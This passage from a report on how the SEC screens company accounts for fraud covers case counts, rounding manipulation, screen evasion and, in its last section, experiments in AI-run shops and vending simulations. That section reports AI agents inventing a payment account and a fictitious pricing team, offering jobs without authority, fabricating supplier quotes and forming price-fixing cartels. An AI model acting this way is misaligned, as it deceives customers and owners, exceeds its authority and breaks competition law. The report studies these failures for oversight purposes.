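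Such delays are normal. Cleary Gottlieb (2026) notes that a financial reporting investigation involves large volumes of records and needs several lawyers, investigative accountants and data specialists. In a statement reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC said that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. David Woodcock, who became head of Enforcement in May 2026, wants to shorten the delays. According to Sher Tremonte's *Fall 2026 Update on SEC and CFTC Enforcement* (2026), he warned defence lawyers in September that his staff would go to court promptly over delayed responses to subpoenas.

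If the staff think they can prove a violation, they usually send the company or person a Wells notice, which lists the charges they intend to recommend and invites a reply. The commissioners then vote on whether to bring the case. By the time the public hears of it, the two sides have often finished negotiating. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that the SEC brought 12 administrative proceedings against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, and that all 12 ended on the day they began. Three of the four lawsuits it filed in court continued past the first day.

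Many investigations end without charges. The SEC first published the number in its results for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports 1,095 matters closed without action and 303 standalone actions, which are new cases that do not simply follow from an earlier conviction or injunction. Staff therefore closed between three and four matters for every new case. The two figures cover different files, and that year's change of leadership may have increased closures. But someone had already judged each of those matters worth opening, so a flag that no one has reviewed must have a much smaller chance of ending in a case.

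### Why a score is not enough

Bauguess and Atkins have ruled out bringing a case on a model's output alone, partly because of what the SEC has to prove. In a civil case, it must show that its allegations are more likely true than not. For the most serious fraud charges, it must also show that the accused knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. A score is calculated from the company's figures and contains no information about what anyone knew.

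The score is also too weak statistically. Even in RUSBoost's corrected top 1 per cent, the odds are about 35 to 1 against fraud at a flagged company. To make fraud more likely than not, the staff need further evidence at least 35 times as common at fraudulent companies as at honest ones. A change of auditor is only about twice as common at fraudulent companies (26 per cent against 12), so it raises the probability of fraud from 2.8 per cent to about 6 per cent. The staff would need five independent clues of that strength to raise it above 50 per cent.

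Evidence from inside the company can be much stronger. If the warehouse records show that machines booked as sold in December left in January, the entry was wrong. An email in which the finance chief asks for the earlier date also shows that she knew it was wrong. Honest companies rarely have such documents, so one of them can count for more than all the ratios in the filing.

The SEC doesn't always have to prove intent. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit in Enforcement Division* points to two provisions that make a company liable for inaccurate books or inadequate internal controls, whatever its managers meant to do. Investigators can bring a case under these provisions if they can show that an entry had no support, even if they can't show why someone made it. A screen is better suited to finding this kind of violation than one that requires intent,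 but the staff still have to see the entry and ask for the calculation behind it.

Using a score in court also poses a practical problem, because the defendant would be entitled to challenge the model and the SEC would probably have to reveal the variables and weights it has kept secret.

### Cases the SEC's data helped to start

The SEC has credited few accounting cases to its screens. In *SEC Prioritizes Prosecution of Issuer Reporting and Disclosure Abuses*, a law firm's summary of Ceresney's speech, Clark (2016) wrote that the agency had "pursued five actions based upon CIRA". The SEC's published text of the speech does not contain this figure. Ceresney may have added it when he spoke, or Clark may have misunderstood him.

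Even if the figure is right, it is small. Ceresney said the SEC brought 114 actions over companies' reporting and disclosure in fiscal 2015, the year it announced CIRA, and five would be about 4 per cent of those. Clark did not name the five, and "based upon" could mean that a case began with a dashboard or that staff checked one after receiving a tip.

The EPS Initiative is better documented because the SEC named the cases itself. EPS stands for earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares. The initiative used data analysis to look for accounting violations connected with earnings management. The SEC announced the initiative's first two cases on 28 September 2020.

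| Company | Date | What the SEC found | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (carpets) | September 2020 | Unsupported adjustments that raised income when results were heading below forecasts | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial (bank) | September 2020 | An allowance that did not follow the bank's stated method, reversed in a quarter when it would have missed forecasts | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group | August 2021 | Late recording of losses from lawsuits | $6 million |
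| Rollins (pest control) | April 2022 | Unsupported cuts to reserves | $8 million |
| Gentex (car parts) | February 2023 | An unsupported cut to the amount set aside for bonuses | $4 million |

In each case, the accounting helped the company meet analysts' forecasts, often by a single cent. The five penalties total $24.5 million, less than the $40 million that the agribusiness company ADM alone paid in an accounting fraud case in January 2026. Though modest, the initiative's cases are the clearest evidence that searching filings can lead the SEC to violations that the companies had not disclosed.

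### The cent, worked through

A hypothetical company has 60 million shares and $1 billion of assets, and analysts expect it to earn 35 cents a share for the quarter. Two weeks after the quarter ends, its books show a profit of $20.64 million, or 34.4 cents a share. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so it is about to announce 34 cents and miss the forecast.

To round up to 35 cents, it needs 34.5 cents a share, or $20.70 million. The gap is $60,000 after tax, which at a tax rate of 25 per cent is $80,000 before tax. The finance chief tells the controller to reduce this quarter's bonus expense by $80,000. The entry is:

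- reduce the liability for unpaid bonuses by $80,000
- reduce bonus expense by $80,000

No cash moves, but profit rises to $20.70 million, and the company announces that it has met expectations. If it still intends to pay the full bonus, it must record the missing $80,000 in a later quarter, which makes the next forecast harder to meet.

The entry added only 0.3 per cent to the quarter's profit. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5 per cent is immaterial, but the SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 also takes other factors into account. Bandy, Lawrence and Correia, in *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit Within Enforcement Division*, explain that a much smaller adjustment can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, or if managers directed it to manipulate the results. They add that the SEC can bring a disclosure case where the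 accounting was proper but a sales practice helped the company meet its guidance.

A model based on accruals would not detect this entry, because the $80,000 is 0.008 per cent of the company's assets, while the machine maker in the earlier example had discretionary accruals of 7.4 per cent. A screen for this kind of manipulation needs other inputs. It can divide net income by the number of shares to get the unrounded earnings per share of 34.5 cents, and compare the announced figure with analysts' forecasts from a commercial database.

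One quarter is not suspicious, since an honest company will sometimes earn exactly 34.5 cents. A screen would flag a company that repeatedly meets its forecasts exactly or beats them by a cent, with unrounded earnings just above the half-cent each time. The method also needs precise accounts. If this company reports its profit to the nearest thousand dollars, the unrounded figure is accurate to about a thousandth of a cent. If it reports to the nearest million, the figure could be off by up to 0.8 cents in either direction, too large an error to show whether the company rounded up.

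Investigators would then ask when the controller made the entry, who told him to, and what calculation supported it. Reducing the expense would be correct if the bonus depended on annual profit and profit was running below target, and a calculation made at the time would show this. The cases in the table depended largely on whether companies had such support.

### The missing fours

Nadya Malenko, Joseph Grundfest and Yao Shen studied this kind of rounding in *Quadrophobia*, which Malenko and Grundfest first circulated as a working paper in 2009. They looked at the first digit after the decimal point of earnings per share in cents. A company at 34.4 cents, for example, needs only a tenth of a cent more to round up to 35. If nobody interfered, each digit from zero to nine would appear about a tenth of the time, but they found that fours were significantly rarer.

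Some companies persistently reported unusually few fours, and they were more likely to restate their accounts later, appear in an AAER and face class actions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had sent questions about rounding to at least ten companies by June 2018.

This screen needs no labels and very little data, but it produces some false alarms by chance. Over ten years of quarterly results, an honest company should have about four fours. The probability that it has none is 0.9 to the power of 40, or 1.5 per cent, so in a market of 7,400 companies about 110 honest ones would have none. With only five years of results, the probability rises to 12 per cent, or about 900 companies. The screen is therefore weak evidence against a young company, and even against an old one it needs support from a second sign, such as a run of forecasts met by a cent.

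Once the SEC had used rounding to choose whom to investigate, later AAERs became a less independent test of the method, because those choices would strengthen the link between missing fours and AAERs.

### Tips, restatements and screens

Ceresney said that the SEC's accounting investigations had historically started from restatements or other public disclosures. A restatement is strong evidence because the company admits that its figures were wrong. But it comes late, when investors may already have lost money. Companies also issued about 800 to 850 restatements a year when he spoke, so the staff still had to choose which ones to investigate.

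Whistleblowers can supply evidence that a screen lacks, since an employee may know who ordered an entry and where the emails are. In fiscal 2015, whistleblowers classed about 18 per cent of their tips as concerning corporate finances and disclosure. The SEC also rewards people who took part in misconduct and then cooperate. By 2016 it had signed 102 agreements with cooperating witnesses, 30 of them in financial fraud investigations.

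Tips also need sorting. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports roughly 26,000 tips in the year to September 2026, and awards of more than $158 million to 65 people. Totals like this can mislead, because two people sent more than half of the SEC's whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024. Some frauds involve so few people that nobody who knows about them has a reason to talk.

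| Source | What staff have at the start | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | An admitted error | After the company corrects its accounts | Most involve no fraud |
| Whistleblower | Knowledge of people and documents | Possibly while the fraud is under way | Depends on someone coming forward |
| Screen | An unusual pattern in published figures | Soon after the filing | Almost all flags are false alarms |

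Staff can also use a screen to decide which tips to bring forward, but a low score is no reason to dismiss a tip. The top 1 per cent of RUSBoost's scores included about 4.3 per cent of frauds and about 1 per cent of honest companies, so a high score multiplies the odds of fraud by about 4.4. If one tip in ten about false accounts is true, a high score for the company raises the probability of fraud from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent. A low score lowers it only to 9.7 per cent, because the screen misses nearly all frauds.

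### How Corporation Finance chooses filings

Most companies encounter the SEC's selection process through a filing review, not an investigation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists six factors for the staff to weigh when they decide whether to review a company more often than the minimum of once every three years:

1. a material restatement of its results
2. a share price that is significantly more volatile than other companies'
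3. a large market value
4. for emerging companies, an unusual ratio of share price to earnings
5. operations that significantly affect an important part of the economy
6. anything else the SEC considers relevant

The division's draft guidance covered only the third. According to the 2025 audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General, staff had no instructions on which data to use for the others or how volatile a share price had to be to count as "significantly" volatile. The audit does not mention CIRA.

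The first four factors would be easy to compute. Restatements, share prices, market values and earnings are all public, so a program could rank every company on each factor and record why it selected a company. The fifth needs judgement. Several of the factors measure how much harm a misstatement would do instead of how likely one is. A large, stable company with honest accounts scores high on market value because an error there would affect many investors. This resembles the earlier rule of ranking companies by probability multiplied by loss, but the law doesn't specify how the staff should combine the factors.

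The auditors found a similar gap in the next step, when staff decide how much of a filing to read. Staff had recorded the scope of only about 40 per cent of the 43 annual report reviews the auditors examined. One industry office had written guidance that matched the depth of a review to the company's characteristics, but the other eight had not adopted it. Management agreed to require reasons for each elective review and to update its guidance on scope, and planned to finish by February 2026.

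Without such records, the SEC can't learn much from its own reviews. If staff don't record that a company was chosen for its volatile share price, the SEC can't later check whether volatile companies had worse accounts. A random sample of reviews like the one described earlier would have the same problem unless staff recorded how thoroughly they read each filing.

Automation has been slow. In December 2022 a contractor recommended that the division use machine learning and AI to allocate filings to staff, screen repeat registration statements and document reviews. Many of the recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025. In the auditors' survey of staff, only 24 of 109 believed the filing process could be automated even partly. But when asked to explain their answers, 49 of 91 suggested something to automate, such as gathering financial ratios. They were clear that software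 should not replace professional judgement.

Staff cuts have made the choice of companies more important. By the time of the audit, 27 of the programme's 299 employees had left or agreed to leave. The division had been completing about 3,350 annual-report reviews a year, about 880 more than the 2,470 that the three-year rule requires. If the remaining 272 employees each do as many reviews as before, they will complete about 3,050, only about 580 more than required. A 9 per cent cut in staff would therefore remove about a third of the reviews that the division can direct at risky companies.

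### Selection rules in Europe

The European Union has written down more of its method, in guidelines from its securities regulator, ESMA, on how national authorities should choose which companies' accounts to examine. Under the guidelines, authorities should combine a risk-based approach with random sampling and rotation, so that every company has some chance of selection and none can expect to avoid examination indefinitely. ESMA's definition of risk combines the probability of a misstatement with its potential effect on markets, which is close to the probability-times-loss rule.

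Italy's regulator, Consob, has put its selection method into its rules for listed companies. Each year it examines the reports of at least a fifth of them, and it sets the risk parameters by formal resolution. It must consider financial data, reports from auditors and boards of statutory auditors, trading in the company's shares and other significant information. It picks some of the companies at random.

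The advantage of these rules over the American arrangement is that part of the selection is random, which lets Italian officials check whether the risk parameters help. The rules do not require machine learning or show how well the selection works.

### Fewer cases and a new accounting unit

The SEC has been bringing fewer cases while trying to improve its detection. The table combines the totals in Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) with public-company case counts that Randall took from a report by Cornerstone Research and New York University.

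| Fiscal year | All enforcement actions | Standalone actions | Actions against public companies and subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 760 | 462 | 68 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | 56 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | 16 |

The 16 cases in fiscal 2026 were the fewest since the database began in fiscal 2010. Cases about companies' reporting and disclosure fell to 8, from about 22 of 56 the year before. Their share rose from 39 per cent to half, which Randall presents as a sign of the agency's new focus on accounting fraud. The top 1 per cent of a screen's list would contain 74 companies, about nine times the number of reporting cases in fiscal 2026.

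The SEC's leaders do not accept case counts as a measure of success. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that the agency returned about $731 million to harmed investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times the previous year's amount. Fewer cases could also mean that companies are behaving better or that the SEC has dropped weak ones. Without a random check of company accounts, outsiders can't tell whether the decline reflects these causes or a loss of capacity. *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* (Corso, 2026) reports that Enforcement lost hundreds of employees over two years, so capacity has certainly fallen.

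The SEC has responded in part with more software, creating an AI Task Force in August 2025 to develop and deploy AI tools across the agency. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), Atkins told a meeting of financial regulators in March 2026 that the tools were meant to support risk assessments, among other work. The SEC's page on the subject quotes him as saying they would "responsibly augment the staff's capacity".

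In September 2026 Woodcock announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Analytics within this effort. By November it had been renamed the Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, following the federal government's new term for AI. WilmerHale expects the office to find anomalies earlier and review documents faster, which would allow investigators to send companies more frequent and more targeted requests with shorter deadlines. Faster review may prove more useful than earlier detection, because the SEC can already produce more flags than it can investigate, and the slow part has been reading what companies send back.

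The other response is a specialist group of lawyers and accountants, the Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which the SEC announced on 5 August 2026. Until then, staff in Washington and the regional offices had handled accounting cases separately. Erroll and Baker (2026), in *SEC Enforcement Launches New Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit*, report that the unit is headed by Timothy Zimmerman, who was previously a senior adviser to Woodcock and, before that, deputy general counsel of an audit firm.

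Woodcock chaired an earlier unit of this kind, the Financial Reporting and Audit Task Force of 2013, which used the AQM early on. The task force became a permanent group, and later reorganisations folded it into the rest of the division. Greenberg Traurig expects the new unit to choose cases from data again, by looking for restatements, corrections of earlier periods' errors, and companies that stand out in their industries. It warns that the staff may be reviewing a company before contacting it.

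The SEC says the unit is already finding problems earlier and speeding up cases. The published results can't yet confirm this, because fiscal 2026 ended eight weeks after the SEC announced the unit. If a fraud case takes two years or more, the first cases the unit finds itself may not appear until late 2028.

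## Keeping the screen useful once companies know about it

Companies have known since 2012 that the SEC screens their accounts, and advisers soon began explaining the screening to them. *SEC Employs New Tools to Detect Earnings Manipulation and Other Illegal Activity*, from the law firm Cooley, described the AQM. DataTracks warned that a company might attract further analysis if its revenue tag differed from its industry's. Such advice can improve filings, but it can also help a dishonest company look ordinary.

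### How a screen loses its value

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Trained screens are especially vulnerable because they learn from companies that were not trying to avoid them. If past fraudsters let unpaid customer bills pile up, the model gives weight to unpaid bills, and the next fraudster may sell its bills to a bank before the year ends.

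New kinds of fraud cause a different problem, because a trained model has no examples of them. Bauguess (2015), in *The Hope and Limitations of Machine Learning in Market Risk Assessment*, listed this among the SEC's unsolved challenges. A peer comparison doesn't need examples of fraud, but it can detect a new scheme only if the scheme changes one of the figures it compares.

Accounting rules also change. Since 2019, American listed companies have had to put most leases on the balance sheet. If a retailer with $200 million of assets rents shops under leases worth $50 million, its assets rise to $250 million although the business has not changed. Accruals of $10 million fall from 5 per cent of assets to 4 per cent. A model trained on older accounts would treat the retailer as if it had grown by a quarter and taken on more debt.

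The last problem is what Bauguess called the "paradox of a successful model". A good model should prevent misconduct, but less misconduct makes the model harder to calibrate. Suppose that 100 companies a year commit fraud, 60 of them by inflating unpaid bills, and that a screen's list of 200 names includes 12 of those 60. If fear of the screen cuts the 60 to 20, a similar list will include only about 4. The screen has prevented 40 frauds, but its precision has dropped from 6 per cent to 2, and a regulator that counts only successful flags might abandon it. Retraining could also do harm, because most of the new fraud labels would come from other schemes. The model would then give less weight to unpaid bills, and inflating them would become safer again.

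### Writing for machine readers

The best evidence that companies adapt comes from the words in their filings. Software often measures a document's tone by counting negative words. For years, researchers used a general-purpose word list from Harvard that suits financial documents badly. It treats "liability" as negative, for example, although in accounts the word means something a company owes. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists designed for financial text, which became widely used in investors' software.

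In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used that publication as a natural experiment. They drew on the SEC's logs of who downloaded 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 2003 to 2016. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and added any traffic the logs attributed to web crawlers. For each filing, they totalled the machine downloads in its first seven days. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

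They then asked whether companies that could expect many machine readers changed their wording after 2011. The table shows how much more these companies' share of negative words changed for each unit of the downloads measure.

| Word list | Compared within an industry | Compared within the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran and McDonald | −0.062 | −0.050 |
| Harvard | +0.010 | +0.029 |

Both figures in the first row are about five times their standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The Harvard row helps to rule out the possibility that the heavily downloaded companies had better news after 2011, because good news should have reduced negative words on both lists. Companies with many machine readers and those with few had also followed similar trends before 2011.

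For fraud screens, the study's results on four other word lists may matter more. Loughran and McDonald had also listed litigious words such as "claimant", uncertain words such as "contingency", and words expressing weak or strong confidence. Heavy use of these words had predicted outcomes such as fraud, lawsuits and weak internal controls. After 2011, companies with many machine readers used fewer words of all four kinds. A screen that relied on such words would therefore have lost some of its evidence.

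The SEC has used this type of measure in a screen for investment advisers, which counted negative financial terms. Bauguess cited Loughran and McDonald's article when he described the screen. Advisers could also avoid these words, although Cao and colleagues studied only listed companies.

The machine readers were mostly investors, so the study does not show that companies were trying to mislead a regulator. The logs are also imprecise. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) notes that an entry identifies an anonymised address, not the person who made a decision, and that one analyst may use several addresses. A later test by Cao and colleagues avoids this difficulty by measuring how much of a company's stock belongs to investors who hire AI specialists. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, companies in which these investors held more stock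 reduced the negative tone that BERT measured in their filings more than other companies did.

Companies can't change their wording without limit. Cao and colleagues found less rewording at companies with a high risk of lawsuits, and more at companies that needed outside money. They argue that if rewording had no drawbacks, the signal would quickly become worthless. But companies that need money also have a stronger motive to falsify their accounts, so the signal may weaken first at the companies a fraud screen most needs to catch. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the word list's negative words became less negative over time in annual reports, a sign that the list itself is becoming less useful.

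Some adaptation is welcome. Companies whose filings had more machine readers also made those filings easier for software to process, for instance by separating tables clearly from text. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites earlier evidence that companies disclosed more detail after a rule made disclosures easier to process.

### Less manipulation, or a different kind

There appears to be no published study of how companies changed their accounts after the SEC announced the AQM. The nearest evidence concerns XBRL tagging and the SEC's comment letters.

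The SEC introduced XBRL tagging in three stages, so *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (2019) could compare companies that had started tagging with those that had not. Discretionary accruals, whether positive or negative, became significantly smaller once companies began tagging. Standard tags had this effect, but tags that companies created themselves did not. This fits the idea that managers manage earnings less when outsiders can easily compare their figures. The last stage came in 2011, before Lewis described the AQM, so the companies were probably responding to closer scrutiny in general. *(i)XBRL Adoption and Earnings Management among Private Firms* found a similar decline in Britain, but those companies adopted the format voluntarily and may have been more honest to begin with.

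Smaller accruals don't necessarily mean less manipulation, because managers can also raise profit by changing how the business operates. They can cut advertising or research, offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward, or make more goods than they need so that each unit carries less of the factory's fixed cost. Researchers call this real earnings management. It is usually legal if the company discloses it properly, and it doesn't depend on an accounting estimate that a reviewer could challenge.

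Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters*, studied companies that had just met or barely beaten an earnings benchmark. In the two years after a comment letter, these companies manipulated accruals less and real activities more. The change appeared only when an accountant had reviewed the filing and asked at least one accounting question. Letters from lawyers, or about other subjects, made no significant difference.

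Part of the fall in accruals might have happened anyway, because unusually high accruals tend to attract questions and to reverse, but that doesn't explain why real manipulation rose. Earlier research had found the same shift from accruals to real manipulation after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* adds that the increase in real manipulation reduced companies' value, while the quality of discretionary accruals did not improve.

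The evidence that XBRL caused a similar shift is weaker. *Does XBRL disclosure management solution influence earnings release efficiency and earnings management?* links one way of implementing XBRL to less accrual manipulation and more real manipulation. Szívós and Poszavecz (2026), in *From Accruals to Real Activities*, report the same shift among 223 Italian companies after tagging became compulsory in 2021. But they measure real manipulation as abnormal cash flow, minus abnormal production costs, plus abnormal discretionary spending. Discounts lower the first term, overproduction raises the second and spending cuts lower the third, so manipulation should make the total fall. They found that the total rose, which on their own definition would mean less real manipulation.

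### A company just under the cut-off

Suppose a screen measures discretionary accruals correctly and flags any company where they exceed 5 per cent of assets, and companies know the threshold. A company with $200 million of assets would honestly report a profit of $20 million, but its managers want to report $31 million. If they get the extra $11 million entirely from generous estimates, discretionary accruals are 5.5 per cent of assets and the screen flags the company.

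Instead, they take $9.8 million, or 4.9 per cent of assets, from estimates. They get the other $1.2 million from a December promotion, when customers pay cash for $30 million of goods they would otherwise have bought in January. Because of the deep discounts, the company earns only 4 cents on each dollar of these sales.

The regulator's second measure is based on cash. Companies in this industry typically generate 12 cents of operating cash for each dollar of sales. Researchers' versions of the measure also account for the change in sales. Figures are in millions of dollars unless marked as percentages.

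| | Honest accounts | Estimates only | Estimates and discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 300 | 300 | 330 |
| Profit | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Discretionary accruals | 0 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| As a share of assets | 0% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Operating cash | 36.0 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Cash expected from sales | 36.0 | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| Shortfall as a share of assets | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

The promotion keeps the company under the accruals cut-off but costs it $2.4 million in cash, because the goods it sold for $1.2 million in December would have brought in $3.6 million in January at normal prices. Investors bear that loss, so the company's knowledge of the cut-off has made the manipulation more expensive for the people the cut-off was supposed to protect.

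The second measure isn't conclusive, because an honest company clearing old stock would show the same shortfall. The managers could also hide their shortfall by cutting advertising by $2.4 million, which would bring operating cash back to the expected $39.6 million and also raise profit. The cut would change a third measure, which tracks advertising.

### More measures and more false alarms

Adding measures makes it harder for a company to hide, but the regulator has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the accruals and cash measures each flag 5 per cent of honest companies, independently of each other. In a market of 7,400 honest companies, flagging those that fail either test produces about 720 false alarms, compared with 370 for one test. Flagging only those that fail both tests produces about 19 false alarms, but it misses the company in the example, which passes the accruals test.

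In the studies of comment letters and Sarbanes-Oxley, manipulation moved from accruals to real activities. That supports watching both, but it doesn't show that a combined screen catches more fraud. Measures that managers can't easily control may help most. Bauguess gave the example of a company with a poor share price, fast-growing inventory, slow sales and a new auditor. Managers can't simply choose the share price, though they can influence sales by timing a promotion.

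Cooley's article also mentions the first-digit test based on Benford's law, but anyone who knows the rule can invent figures that follow it.

### Secrecy

Cao and colleagues' results indirectly support keeping a screen secret, because companies began to avoid the words on the new list only after it was published. The BERT result suggests that a company doesn't need to understand a model to adapt to it. Google published the model, so anyone could test a draft on it. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that investor relations departments already test drafts with software.

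Evasion could become a problem as the SEC adopts AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* says the agency can't put confidential data into public-facing models but can use powerful models in secure government clouds or its own data centres. If companies can buy the same underlying models, they can use them to check drafts for suspicious passages before filing. The SEC would then have to rely on secret instructions or on evidence the companies don't control.

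Secrecy also weakens over time, because the SEC publishes its comment letters and a company can study which accounts drew questions at its competitors. Outsiders also can't check a private model the way Walker checked Bao and colleagues' screen. A reasonable compromise is to publish a screen's error rates every year, let independent experts inspect the model in confidence, and keep its variables and cut-offs private.

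### Retraining and random review

Bauguess recommended recalibrating a model with the outcomes of its use. The Zavitsanos team's results give some support for keeping a model up to date, since they got worse when the team left out the two most recent years of training data. But an AAER comes about five years after the fraud, so if someone invents a new scheme in 2026, yearly retraining on AAERs may teach the model nothing about it until around 2031. Restatements arrive sooner, but most involve no fraud.

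Staff can update a peer comparison like the AQM without waiting for labels, by refitting its regression every year on the latest filings. Once every company has applied a change such as the lease rule, the refitted model will treat its effects as normal, but it will also treat any manipulation that becomes common as normal.

Random review gives companies no cut-off to stay under. It also measures a screen's accuracy and can turn up schemes nobody has thought to look for. The evidence for it is indirect but fairly strong, because the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients worked in much the same way. However, the new auditors could see those companies' books, and the SEC's reviewers usually can't.

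Random review is also likely to deter little fraud. If staff pick 300 of 7,400 companies at random each year, a company whose fraud lasts two years has only about an 8 per cent chance of being reviewed in that time. The comment-letter study suggests that the questions matter too, because only accounting questions from accountants changed what companies did. If reviewers ask only about estimates, managers can turn to discounts and spending cuts instead, so reviewers should also ask about those.

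## Deciding what to collect from AI-run firms

The SEC can screen listed companies because the law makes them file accounts in a standard form. No regulator appears to collect anything comparable from AI-run firms, meaning companies in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions. Before a supervisor could screen thousands of these firms for drift (a firm's gradual departure from what the humans entitled to direct it want), it would have to decide which records to demand. A few small experiments in which AI agents ran real or simulated businesses give some idea of what those records would need to contain.

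### Shops run by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic had its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers for about a month, while people did the physical work. It was told to make a profit but lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, gave some goods away and sold metal cubes at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

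A follow-up of the same name, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots.

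Simulations show similar progress and gaps. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and then sent an emergency email about fees charged after the closure. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that Claude Opus 4 beat the human benchmark in May 2025, and that by the end of that year the best models could run a real machine at a profit. Most agents still do poorly on harder tasks. *AutoVend* (2026) had five agents run a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and four did worse than a simple rule-based method of controlling stock.

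Andon has since moved on to businesses with rent and staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop whose AI manager, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports rent of $7,500 a month. In September, Andon opened its software to outside operators under the name Pion. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that a person sets the strategy and the agents get email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts, but that the projects were still losing money. Another company, Skyfall AI, has bought three businesses for its own system to run. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue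 at one has grown by 127.7 per cent, while revenue at another is still 3 per cent below its level at purchase.

This evidence is thin because the companies that ran the experiments supplied most of the results, the businesses are tiny, and the customers were unusual. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, says that people at each site tried to trick the agents several times on most days. Ordinary customers would probably cause fewer failures, though some would have a stronger motive to try.

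### What the accounts would have shown

The table takes incidents from these experiments and asks whether an accountant reading only the business's accounts would have noticed them.

| Incident | Trace in the accounts | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Clear: a loss on each sale | Purchase and sales records |
| 120 eggs ordered for a café with no stove | Slight: some wasted stock | Purchase orders |
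| $50,000 of store credit sold for $1,000 | Partial: $1,000 of cash and goods owed | The order and the chat before it |
| Customers told to pay an invented account | Slight: some missing payments | Messages to customers |
| An illegal contract to fix the price of onions months ahead | None: staff stopped it | Messages between the agents |
| A job offered without authority, at $10 an hour | None: nobody started work | Messages |
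| An invented pricing team with its own compliance officer | None | Messages, checked against a staff list |
| An attendance policy that the AI manager lost track of | None: wages looked normal | The policy and the shift records |

The accounts show bad trading fairly well, but they show almost nothing of the incidents in which an agent exceeded its authority or described the business falsely, which are closer to drift. The store credit falls between the two. Andon's agent was willing to offer it within a few messages, but much of the loss might not appear in the accounts until the customer collected the goods.

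When an Andon founder asked who kept prices fair, the agent invented a pricing team with four roles and a review process that was "documented and audited regularly". It then supplied four names. A supervisor who sent AI-run firms a questionnaire about their controls could get similarly invented answers.

Profit can also be a misleading sign, because misconduct sometimes raises it without any false figures. A fraud screen looks for overstated profit, and none of the profit in the following simulations was overstated. Futurism describes a simulation with competing machines in which a Claude model organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulations a later model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes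 when it bargained with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. At one point it had recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money, although it still sometimes fixed prices. It seems to have earned less partly because, at its highest setting, it wrote so much reasoning that the software had to compress its memory more than twice as often. A supervisor who ranked the models by profit would have preferred the earlier ones, which cheated more.

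Whether a cartel counts as drift depends on what the owners want. If they wanted lawful profit, the agent has departed from their wishes. If they are happy with the cartel, the firm is following human direction and breaking the law, which is a matter for the competition authority.

### Records instead of accounts

Annual accounts would arrive too late for most of this. Andon's Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026, and within weeks Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that it had less than $5,000 of its budget left. A business like that could fail before it filed anything. Most AI-run firms would probably also be unlisted, and unlisted American companies generally don't publish accounts.

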